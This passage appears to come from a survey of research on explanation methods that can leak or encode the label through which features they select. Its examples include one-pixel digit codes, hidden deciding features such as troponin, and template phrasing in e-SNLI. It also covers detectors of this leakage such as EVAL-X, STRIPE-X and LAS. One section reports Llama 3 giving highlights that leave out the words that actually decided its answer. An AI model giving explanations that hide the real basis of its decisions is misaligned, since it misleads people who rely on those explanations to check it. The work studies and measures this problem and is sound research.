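The MGR paper assumes that each explainer starts out favouring the real evidence with probability P, and otherwise favours a remark that merely correlates with the label, and that the reader follows the majority. If P is 0.6, the reader goes wrong 40% of the time with one explainer, 35% with three and 27% with nine. The risk approaches zero as more explainers are added, provided that P is above 0.5 and the explainers start independently. This argument covers only correlations already in the data. For codes, the paper argues that several explainers produce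 more varied selections, which are harder to overfit. In tests on beer and hotel reviews, MGR improved F1 by up to 20.9% over earlier methods.

Developers keep only one of the explainers, so the explainers have to converge by the end of training. They all learn from the same reader, so the objective doesn't prevent them from converging on a shared code.

### Readers that learn from full reviews

DAR, the repair in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, adds a reader that the explainer cannot influence. Liu and colleagues train this second reader on full reviews and then freeze it. The explainer must select words from which both the co-trained reader and the frozen reader can predict the label:

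loss = L_co-trained + L_frozen + penalties for length and gaps

The frozen reader was never trained on hyphens selected for negative reviews, so it has no basis for associating them with negative sentiment. On beer reviews, DAR's F1 for palate was 66.6, compared with 58.0 for A2R. On full hotel reviews, DAR's co-trained reader reached 95.5% accuracy for service and 98.0% for cleanliness, although it was never trained on full reviews. The Lei design's reader was at chance on both. These accuracy results are better evidence than a higher F1 that DAR's reader has learned what the words mean.

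The explainer can still encode the answer in two ways. First, the frozen reader was trained only on full reviews, so it may react unpredictably to fragments, and the explainer can exploit those reactions. REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, instead trains its evaluator on randomly masked inputs. Second, the explainer can select real evidence for the frozen reader and add a filler word that signals the answer only to the co-trained reader.

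FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, does not use joint training. First, a classifier learns from full texts. A scoring method then rates how much each word mattered to the classifier, and a threshold turns the scores into a rationale. Finally, a new reader learns from the rationales. Training therefore never rewards the explainer for sending a signal that the reader can decode.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested how accurately a model's decision could be predicted from the mask alone, and their results give mixed support for FRESH. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 54.2% for FRESH, close to the 50% expected by chance and well below the 69.1% for the Lei design. On the Elec dataset the two were similar, at 58.4% for FRESH and 60.8% for the Lei design. On the Evidence Inference dataset, where chance is 33.3%, accuracy was higher for FRESH, at 38.9% compared with 33.5%. Even when training doesn't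 reward encoding the decision in the mask, the selection can still happen to correlate with the decision, and a newly trained reader can learn that correlation.

### Whether the bottleneck makes a model interpretable

A model can mislead its users even when the mask contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg call one such case the "dominant selector". In their example, a reviewer is "disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The explainer could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed" because that word will lead the reader to the same verdict. The reader does use "disappointed", but the decision came from "Iran". A developer who checked the highlight to find out why the model misjudges films about Iran would see nothing wrong.

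Zheng and colleagues also blame the explainer, which nobody understands. They compare rationales to the features in the last layers of an image classifier. Those features group similar images, yet few people accept them as an explanation, because an opaque network produced them. They ask what about the model is interpretable if the explainer and the reader are both opaque.

Their tests with near-synonyms suggest that better accuracy doesn't solve this. They tested the Lei design and a highlighting model by Bastings and colleagues that lets the explainer give words partial weight. The Bastings model was more accurate on five-way film sentiment, at 47.3% against 43.3%. But when replacing a word left its prediction the same, it still changed which words it selected about a third of the time, and over 70% of those changes affected words other than the replaced one.

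The two critiques recommend different remedies. Jacovi and Goldberg propose "predict-select-verify", in which the model first decides from the full text, then selects words that support the decision, and then checks that those words lead to the same decision. The highlight serves only as evidence for a decision already made, and the original model loses no accuracy. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come before prediction. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure runs the model on sentences with missing words, which differ from its training data and may produce arbitrary predictions.

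Researchers who build these models have replied only briefly to this objection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that A2R's attention path makes the explainer more interpretable, but they don't test this, and elsewhere in the paper they describe attention as a much less faithful form of explanation. The DAR paper argues that training a reader only on rationales ensures faithfulness, so researchers can concentrate on plausibility. This argument concerns the reader, so it doesn't answer the objection, which is about the explainer.

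A stronger reply changes the goal. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, by Liu, Niu and colleagues, aims to find the words in the data that support the label, whatever model is used. Human annotations can test whether the selected words support it, and how the explainer found them matters less. This goal is reasonable for uses such as cleaning training data, but it doesn't help a person who wants to dispute a particular decision. Liu, Niu and colleagues also accept Zheng and colleagues' point that existing repairs cannot guarantee to prevent degeneration.

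### An adversary that looks for codes

Their own repair targets correlations that the explainer adds to clean data, such as a link between full stops and praise, which cleaning the dataset cannot prevent. If 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain full stops, and the explainer selects a full stop in 600 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones, then 60% of the rationales with a full stop come from positive reviews. In symbols, a pattern T can satisfy P(Y | T) = P(Y) while P(Y | T, g) differs from P(Y), where Y is the label and g is the explainer.

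To find such patterns, Liu, Niu and colleagues add an attacker, a network that selects words from each review to make the reader predict the wrong label. If the reader has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. Position codes are vulnerable too, because the attacker can choose the same positions as the explainer. But if the reader relies on real praise, the attacker can't find any to select in a thoroughly negative review.

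Training alternates between two steps. Let Z be the explainer's selection and Z_A the attacker's. For a yes/no label:

- The attacker learns to make the reader predict 1 − Y from Z_A.
- The explainer and the reader learn to predict Y from Z, and the reader also learns to output 50/50 on Z_A.

The second step teaches the reader to ignore whatever the attacker found, so the explainer gains less by selecting it.

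Many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so the attacker will sometimes select real evidence. The reader's target for praise is then 1 when the praise comes from a positive review and 0.5 when the attacker took it from a negative one. If both are equally common, the reader learns to predict the average, 0.75, which still means "positive". If praise is more common in positive reviews, the reader's confidence is higher.

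The attacker changed the reader's predictions at what the paper calls a "remarkably high" rate on all three beer datasets when tested against the ordinary Lei design, and about half the time against the repaired version. Liu, Niu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reader had learned meaningless patterns and the repaired one had not. The first conclusion is plausible, but some attacks may have succeeded by selecting a real complaint from a mostly positive review. The attacker's lower success rate against the repaired reader is partly a direct result of training, which pushes that reader towards 50/50 on exactly these selections.

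The rationales' F1 also rose in all nine beer experiments, which covered three aspects and three selection lengths. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8, for appearance with 10% of the words selected, and the smallest was 0.9 points. For service in hotel reviews, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1. Adding the attacker to FR also raised F1 for appearance, from 50.8 to 57.7 with 10% selected. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be noise.

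The attacker would have difficulty finding a code that works only alongside real evidence. In a negative review, it can copy the filler word that signals "positive", but the review may contain no praise to go with it. The reader therefore learns to ignore the filler word on its own, but could still rely on it when praise is present.

### Pretrained language models often select worse words

Most of these experiments use small recurrent networks. The Lei design usually selects worse rationales when it uses BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, even though BERT should understand the reviews better. In the DAR experiments, a BERT version of the Lei design predicted 92.1% of appearance ratings correctly, but its rationales had an F1 of only 20.5.

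Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared encoders on beer reviews with correlated ratings. For smell, the Lei design had an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. FR also fell with BERT, from 50.2 with one recurrent layer to 39.5. They counted a review as an outright failure if the prediction was right, the rationale had at most 20% overlap with the annotated evidence, and at least 30% of the selected words were punctuation or function words such as "the" and "of". With BERT, 47.7% of the test reviews were failures by this definition, and 12.4% were when the 30% threshold was raised to 50%.

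They attribute much of the problem to how BERT mixes information. Each of its 12 layers lets every word draw on all the others, so by the last layer the vectors for different words in a text have become very similar. This makes it harder for the explainer to separate evidence from filler, and a powerful reader can still fit the poor selections. Measurements on hotel reviews fit this account. Word vectors differed from one another much less in the final layer than in earlier ones, in BERT and in two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. BERT also picked up correlations between aspects more strongly than a recurrent model did. A BERT classifier trained only on appearance ratings predicted smell and palate better than a recurrent one that was equally good at appearance.

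Some repairs work with pretrained models. With BERT, the slower-reader method had an F1 of 85.0 for the appearance aspect, compared with 14.7 for the Lei design and 29.8 for FR. DAR reached 72.8. Those experiments used reviews chosen to reduce the correlation between aspects, so the task was easier than the one Yuan and colleagues set.

Yuan and colleagues' repair, PLMR, splits BERT in two. The first seven layers act as the explainer, and the last two of these discard words step by step. The remaining five layers act as the reader, which also trains on the full text so that it can't depend entirely on poor selections. On the correlated reviews, PLMR reached an F1 of 64.0 for smell, compared with 32.0 for the Lei design and 49.1 for the best earlier method with BERT. Performance peaked when the explainer used about half of the layers, which supports the idea that later layers blur the words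 together.

But the split may weaken the guarantee that hidden words do not affect the prediction. The paper's equations give the reader masked text, but BERT's middle layers normally receive vectors computed by earlier layers. If PLMR's reader receives those vectors for the selected words, they already contain information from the rest of the review. The vector for a single full stop could then encode the review's verdict, even if the choice of that full stop revealed nothing.

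## One-pixel digit explanations and a definition of encoding

The two-part design also works on images and tables of measurements, where the explainer selects pixels or columns instead of words and the reader predicts from that selection. Researchers often compare newer methods with two such systems, L2X and INVASE. L2X provided a stark example of an explanation that carries an answer in its form when it identified handwritten digits while showing a single pixel.

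### Learning which features to show

L2X explains the outputs of an existing classifier. The user chooses a number k. For each input, the explainer selects up to k features, L2X sets the rest to zero, and the reader tries to reproduce the classifier's output. In the notation of *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022), training maximises the average of

Σ_y p_m(y | x) × log p_θ(y | x · z)

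over inputs x and masks z. Here p_m is the classifier, p_θ is the reader, and x · z is the input with its hidden features set to zero. The explainer and the reader both learn from this one quantity.

The main attraction of trained explainers was their speed. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, run the classifier on many altered copies of an input to explain one output. In tests in *Learning to Explain* (2018), which introduced L2X, the trained explainer was the most efficient method because it needs only one pass through a network.

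INVASE (2019) lets the number of features vary. Its explainer computes a probability for each feature and shows the feature with that probability, and the training objective subtracts a penalty λ for each feature shown. A baseline network that receives the full input makes training less noisy without changing which selections score best.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, even in theory, L2X selects the features that carry the most information about the output only under two conditions. The classifier must output the true probability of each label given the input, and the reader must output the true probability given only the values of the selected features. A jointly trained reader can easily violate the second condition, because it receives a set of features only when the explainer has chosen that set, and the choice may depend on the label.

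### A digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested both systems on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. For each system, they chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a model that received the whole image. For L2X, that setting was a single pixel (k = 1), and its reader still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

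The explainer recognises the digit from the full image, then selects a pixel whose position stands for that digit. A choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits this well.

The lemma that one selected feature can suffice rests on counting masks. With D features, D + 1 masks show at most one feature, including the empty mask. If there are no more than D classes, each class can have its own mask. Showing up to two pixels of an MNIST image allows 307,721 masks, enough to encode degrees of confidence as well as the class.

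The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, and Jethani and colleagues suspect that it trains poorly on inputs with so many features. BASE-X, a jointly trained system they built as a control for their own method, selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. An empty selection can also be part of a code, and it incurs no penalty.

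### Leaving out the feature that decides

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which rule applies. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If its level is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explainer can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image and show only that image, and the reader can infer from it which rule to apply. Troponin never appears in an explanation, although it matters for every patient.

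They prove that this omission is optimal whenever the data follow a decision tree that uses a different set of features at the end of each branch. The reader predicts equally well with or without the deciding feature, and leaving it out avoids one penalty. This would be harder for a person to notice than a one-pixel code, because every feature shown is relevant.

In simulations by Jethani and colleagues, each input had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh decided which of two formulas produced the label. A complete explanation would always include that number. Across three datasets, L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47% and BASE-X in 25% to 35%. The theory predicts 0%. They attribute INVASE's inclusions to incomplete training, and L2X's to values of k that left room for the number without penalty.

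### A reader that learns from random masks

They test explanations with EVAL-X, their evaluator, which they train by flipping a coin for each feature to decide whether to show it. A perfectly trained EVAL-X outputs the true probability of each label given the visible values.

REAL-X uses the same kind of reader to train an explainer. It makes two updates:

- The reader learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs.
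- The explainer learns to select few features from which this reader predicts the label well.

The reader never learns from the explainer's selections, so the two can't develop a private code. BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure and penalty but trains its reader on the selections, which helps to isolate the effect of joint training. The results on digits were:

| System | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
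|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, EVAL-X did barely better than guessing among ten digits. EVAL-X was trained on images that typically showed about 392 of their 784 pixels, and practically never just one, which may lower its scores on sparse images. But this can't explain away the L2X result, since the brightness of one pixel couldn't plausibly give any model 96% accuracy. The INVASE result is harder to interpret. If INVASE shows nearly the same pixels for every digit, its masks can encode little about the digit, and part of the drop to 50.3% may reflect weaknesses in EVAL-X.

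Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the simulated data, which has eleven features, by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets. EVAL-X scored the explanations slightly lower than these models did, and REAL-X ranked first under both. The same check is infeasible for images with 784 pixels because they have too many subsets.

REAL-X also lost 7 points under EVAL-X. Its own reader, like EVAL-X, learned from random masks, so a learned code can't explain the drop. The explainer probably found selections that this reader scored too highly.

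The researchers then used chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. A model with the full image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X scored 75.0% with its own reader and 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. These three EVAL-X scores are near chance and, with 300 test images, too close to rank. REAL-X scored higher under EVAL-X, and its selections lay around the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge heart size.

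Two radiologists looked at the selections for 50 of these X-rays, in random order, and ranked the four systems by whether the selections showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that joint training caused much of the difference. These rankings measure how useful the selections seem to an expert, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

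### Why a retrained reader misses the code

Researchers often test an explanation by hiding part of the input and running the original model on the rest. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its accuracy may drop only because they are unfamiliar. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a 2019 response to this problem, trains a new model on the altered inputs before measuring accuracy.

But retraining on the selections also teaches the new model any code they contain, as *Don't be fooled* warns. For L2X, the training set would consist of one-pixel images with their correct digits, so the new model could also score about 96%. Testing it on new images wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explainer uses the same code on those too.

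### A definition based on conditional dependence

Puli and colleagues turned the informal idea of encoding into a precise condition. Suppose an explanation shows the set of features v, with values a. The reader learns that these features have these values, and also that the explainer chose this set. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise. Then

P(y | explanation) = P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1)

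An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label y and E_v are dependent given x_v = a. This means that knowing whether the explainer chose the features v changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values.

For example, let the input contain three independent fair bits, b, n₁ and n₂, and let the label y equal b. The explainer always hides b. It shows n₁ if b is 0 and n₂ if b is 1. If it shows n₂ and the value is 0, then

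- P(y = 1 | n₂ = 0) = 0.5
- P(y = 1 | n₂ = 0 and the explainer chose n₂) = 1

Someone who uses only the visible value will be right 50% of the time, but also knowing the explainer's rule raises that to 100%.

An explainer that always shows n₁ is useless and one that always shows b is perfect, but neither encodes. A selection can also vary for hidden reasons without encoding. If another random bit decided between n₁ and n₂, the choice would carry no information about the label.

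The definition improves on Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only test, whose result can also depend on where reviewers tend to put their complaints. The new definition covers only what the choice of which words to show adds to the words themselves.

The definition also covers the troponin example. For a given heart image, the explainer's choice to show it reveals that troponin was abnormal, which changes the patient's risk. Puli and colleagues conclude that an explanation that doesn't encode must show all the informative inputs that determined the selection, a property they call "what you see is what you get".

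This definition is strict. Suppose a sentence in a review describes both a terrible film and a disappointing day. An explainer uses the whole sentence to determine that "terrible" refers to the film, then highlights only that word. Many people would accept the highlight, but it encodes, because "terrible" could have referred to the day. A yes/no definition puts this highlight in the same category as the one-pixel code, so it helps to measure how much the choice of highlight reveals.

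### Scores that reward encoding

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector of encoding if it gives its best possible value only to explanations that don't encode, and a strong detector if it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

They test three scores on an example with fair bits a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

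In the paper's analysis, ROAR and FRESH both score an explanation by how poorly the label can be predicted without the selected features, which ROAR masks and FRESH deletes. When c is 1, b and c remain, but b is irrelevant and c alone leaves the label at 50/50. The remaining features are equally uninformative when c is 0. Both methods therefore give the explanation the highest possible score even though it hides c, so neither is even a weak detector of encoding.

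EVAL-X uses the average log-probability that the visible values give to the correct label. Someone who sees a = 1 without knowing c should give y = 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. But the explainer shows a only when c is 1, and then the label matches a 90% of the time. Its score is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

Always showing *c* gives a score of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and always showing *a* gives −0.61. EVAL-X thus scores the encoding explanation highest if explanations may contain only one feature. Without that limit, the best explanation shows *c* together with the relevant bit and scores −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best unrestricted EVAL-X score never encodes. EVAL-X is therefore a weak detector but not a strong one.

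Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average of I(E_v ; y | x_v = a)

The last term is the mutual information between the choice of features and the label, given the visible values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. With α = 20, the value they use, the example works out as follows:

| Features shown | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
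|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| c and the relevant bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector uses −H(y) as a threshold, where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features (0.69 here). Without encoding, the score never falls below this threshold, because the visible values can only reduce the uncertainty. If there is encoding, the penalty term is positive, so a large enough α pushes the score below the threshold.

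The required α depends on the explanation and grows as the amount of encoding shrinks, so a fixed α can miss a small amount of encoding. In practice, another model must estimate the information in the choice, and α = 20 multiplies its errors by 20. The ranking is also debatable, because a strong detector ranks an explanation that always shows pure noise above one that shows the right bit but omits c, and some users would prefer the latter.

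STRIPE-X separated severe from mild encoding on composite images of cats and dogs, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animals set the label. A pure position code scored −5.95, while showing the right animal without the colour scored −0.87. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the right animal without the colour for every image. An explainer can therefore still hide the reason for its choice when the reader can't learn a private code.

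Tests based on accuracy are even less sensitive. In the simulations, several encoding explanations had the same EVAL-X accuracy as the best possible explanation. REAL-X's 86.7% on the digits is also an accuracy, so it can't rule out this kind of encoding.

### Highlights chosen by a language model

An explainer can encode without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, 10,000 short reviews, each containing two adjectives, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama had to classify the sentiment about the movie and select the words that explained its answer.

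It picked "hollow" for the ordinary ending and "resplendent" for the reversed ending. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score on the five most common selections was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

Llama's prompt was to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. These instructions can conflict, so the result may partly reflect the prompt. Still, Llama had no reader to coordinate with and no reward for encoding. It probably left out the ending for the same reason a person might, because the adjective seems to be the answer.

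### Explanations made with the label in hand

Some methods produce a different explanation for each possible label. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, can all show which features support "readmission" or which support "no readmission". *Don't be fooled* calls such methods *class-dependent* and shows that they can leak the label.

Suppose a hospital note contains "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. If the patient was readmitted and the method explains that label, it may give "denies" a low score because the word is evidence against readmission. The top-scoring words then include "chest pain" without "denies", and the chance of readmission might seem to be 80%. On average, such explanations can predict the label better than the complete input does. A selection based only on the input could not do that,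 so the extra accuracy must come from the label.

Explaining the model's predicted label instead removes this advantage on average, because the prediction depends only on the input. But individual explanations can still make the predicted label seem too likely. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a record might miss findings that point towards survival.

The paper tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when many of these methods explained the true label, an evaluator trained on random masks predicted better from their few top features than from the full input. Some of this improvement could come from errors in the evaluator, which may handle short inputs better than long ones. But two new methods that can't leak the label on average, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, improved on the full-input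 score only slightly, so leakage is the more likely cause of most of the improvement.

SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL score features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the labels, so a word like "denies" counts even if it is evidence against the outcome. When every method had to work without the true label, REAL-X scored best on the heart recordings, FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images, and LIME and a variant of SHAP on the notes.

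### Selecting without sight of the rest

The explainers in L2X, INVASE and REAL-X receive the full input before selecting features. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) remove this access in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* because they want a selection to reveal nothing about the label or the hidden features beyond what the visible values reveal.

In one example of the problem, the label is the sum of two bits. If both bits are 1, the explainer shows only the first. If exactly one is 1, it shows only the second, whose value tells the reader which bit is 1. If both are 0, it shows nothing. The reader can always recover both bits and their sum, though it sees fewer than one bit on average.

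Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection is free of leakage if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. If two inputs have the same values for those features, the explainer must be equally likely to make that selection for both, even if they differ elsewhere. This condition is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition, which allows a selection to reveal hidden values that are irrelevant to the label.

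Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features step by step:

1. It starts with every feature hidden.
2. A network that sees only the revealed features decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it chooses more features to reveal, again using only what it has already seen.
4. It can't hide a feature again.

A feature that stays hidden has never influenced any decision, so the selection can't encode its value. This holds even if the explainer and the reader train together. In the troponin example, SUWR would have to reveal the troponin level before using that level to choose an image.

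If any combination of feature values can occur, an explanation that shows only one feature must choose it independently of the input to avoid leakage. A one-pixel explanation of a digit would therefore have to show the same pixel for every image or pick one at random.

To test other methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a task with ten bits and computed the lowest error possible without leakage for each number of visible features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a related model, TabNet, all had errors below this limit. SUWR came close to the limit but did not go below it. REAL-X can get below the limit without a private code because its explainer sees every feature and can pick the ones whose values happen to lead the reader to the right answer. The explainer that shows a or b depending on c does the same thing.

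Leakage gave no such advantage on new data. In simulations with eleven features, SUWR predicted at least as well as the other methods on all six tasks, and it always selected the deciding feature in tasks that had one. The researchers suspect that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. On pictures of clothing, SUWR predicted more accurately from six small patches than a method that shows the same ten patch positions for every image.

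SUWR runs a network at every step, which could be slow for large inputs. Its guarantee covers only which features the prediction used. The network that chooses those features is opaque, so Zheng and colleagues' objection to unexplained explainers still applies.

### Why the joint loss is the wrong target

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, trace the problem to a small difference between two losses. Researchers want to minimise the first, but systems such as INVASE in effect minimise the second:

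- intended loss: average of KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | selected values)) + λ × number selected
- actual loss: average of KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | masked input)) + λ × number selected

KL measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the correct ones. The masked input contains the selected values and a marker, often zero, in place of each hidden feature, so the reader can also learn from the markers.

In the paper's café example, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. An honest explainer always shows the temperature. If it instead hides the temperature on warm days, and the reader learns that a hidden temperature means "warm", the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by λ times the share of warm days. The honest solution therefore never minimises the actual loss.

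The proof assumes that only the range of the temperature matters, not its exact value. It covers any number of classes as well as numerical outputs, so it applies more widely than the proofs by Jethani and colleagues. It also implies that a system can hide the deciding feature at least as often as that feature falls in its most common range, which is 50% of the time if warm and cold days are equally common.

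Training does not have to find such a solution, but the measured rates were close to what one would produce. In simulations where the deciding feature was equally likely to be positive or negative, INVASE identified it as important about 51% of the time, L2X about 58%, and REAL-X always. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that REAL-X avoids leakage, which conflicts with the two analyses from 2024. The results probably differ because REAL-X could show as many features as it needed in these simulations, whereas Puli and colleagues limited it to one.

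Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data. If it hides a temperature, the reader sees another ordinary temperature and can't easily tell that it is fake. The system also blends real and random values in varying proportions instead of fully showing or hiding each feature. In the simulations, it identified the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases. On labels simulated from real credit data, it found more of the relevant features than INVASE on all three tasks with a deciding feature. On one task without such a feature, however, it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found 100%.

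Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if features were either fully shown or fully hidden and the random values replacing hidden features fitted the visible ones perfectly. Their proof treats the set of selected features as fixed, but the explainer chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose the input contains the label as one bit, plus ten random bits. The explainer hides the label bit. If the label is 1, it keeps the random bits that are 1 and replaces the others with new random bits. If the label is 0, it keeps the zeros instead. The reader receives about 75% ones when the label is 1 and 25% when it is 0, and can guess the label correctly about 95% of the time by taking the majority value. A length penalty would discourage this code here, because the code keeps about five features and showing the label bit takes only one. The penalty would offer less protection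 if the real evidence were spread over many features.

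## Written explanations that give away the label

A highlighting model can only choose words already in the input, while an explainer that writes its own sentences can use any word in its vocabulary. *e-SNLI* uses a vocabulary of about 12,000 words for its explainers, so a single word can carry up to 13.6 bits, and identifying one of three labels takes only 1.6 bits. A written explanation can also state the answer directly or hint at it through sentence structure.

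### Phrasing that reveals the label

*e-SNLI* is a dataset for natural-language inference. Annotators saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and wrote why the label was correct. The label was "entailment" if the hypothesis followed from the premise, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral".

Annotators often used set phrases. They wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "It can either be X or Y" for contradictions. The researchers tried to remove explanations that merely copied the two sentences into such a phrase. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, they compared the explanations with a list of 56 templates and had annotators rewrite any that were within ten edits of a template, which amounted to 11% of all explanations.

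The explanations still gave the label away. A network given only the explanation predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time, compared with 67% for a network given only the hypothesis. Part of this accuracy comes from the explanations' meaning, as in "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which gives a real reason for a contradiction. But the sentence template alone is often enough, since "Not every … is a …" indicates "neutral" whatever words fill the gaps.

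In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) used these frames to search for inputs on which a model contradicts its own explanations. For example, they took "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", which explains a contradiction, and put it into the entailment frame as "Eat implies sleep". In all but 2.6% of the test cases, the explanation had a negation to delete or a known template to swap.

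Camburu and colleagues see the templates as a natural consequence of the task. This seems right, because there are only so many ways to say that one sentence doesn't follow from another. The annotators had no reader to coordinate with, so the templates aren't a private code. But a model that imitates the annotators will learn the templates along with the reasons.

### Explaining before or after the answer

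*e-SNLI* presents one model that answers first and one that explains first. In the answer-first model, a classifier predicts the label, and a text generator then writes an explanation that begins with that label. In the explain-first model, the generator writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained reader predicts the label from the explanation alone.

The answer-first model was slightly more accurate, at 83.96% against 81.71% for the best explain-first version, but its explanations were much worse. When the researchers graded samples by hand, with partial credit for incomplete reasons, the answer-first model's explanations scored 34.68% and the explain-first model's scored 64.27%.

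In an answer-first model, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The generator also already has the label, so it can pick the matching template without working out a reason, much like the label-aware explainer for beer reviews. In an explain-first model, the answer does depend on the explanation's text, but the generator can decide the label internally when it chooses between "implies" and "doesn't mean". The reader then needs only that phrase to recover the label.

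*e-SNLI* argues that explaining first gives more grounds to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. Its results only partly support this. The reader found the right label more often than the generator gave a full and correct explanation, so some correct labels must have come from wrong or incomplete explanations.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) score explanations by how much they help the observer predict those outputs. Their observer, the simulator, is a 220-million-parameter T5 language model. They train it to predict the answers of the model being explained. Unlike the readers of highlighted words, it receives the full input as well as the explanation.

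The simulator's accuracy alone is a poor score, because the simulator may be able to guess the answer from the input, or the explanation may simply state it. Hase and colleagues therefore have the simulator make three predictions for each case: from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They randomly leave out the input or the explanation during training so that one simulator can do all three. The gain for a case is

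gain = [right with input and explanation] − [right with input alone]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A case is *leaking* if the simulator finds the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average of the two groups' mean gains:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain in leaking cases + mean gain in non-leaking cases)

Suppose a model explains 1,000 answers, and 900 of the explanations leak.

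| Group | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 630 | 900 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 32 | −28 points |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 932 | +24.2 points |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points when they give the answer away and lower it by 28 points when they don't. LAS averages the two effects, so it is (30 − 28) / 2 = 1 point, compared with a raw gain of 24.2 points.

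LAS corrects for leakage only partly, because within the leaking group it still compares a simulator that has been given the answer with one that hasn't. If the non-leaking explanations in this example had made no difference, LAS would be 15 points, even if every leaking explanation contained only the answer. The groups are also imprecise, because with three possible answers, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still be right about a third of the time, and LAS counts those explanations as leaking.

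Hase and colleagues tested LAS on SNLI, the inference dataset that *e-SNLI* extends, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Both had human-written explanations. Based on the simulator's predictions, about 97% of the human explanations for SNLI and about 85% of those for CommonsenseQA leaked the label.

They compared these with four kinds of model. Two write the explanation from the input alone, and the other two write it for a given answer. In one of those last two, the explainer writes a separate explanation for each possible answer, and a second model uses the explanations to choose an answer.

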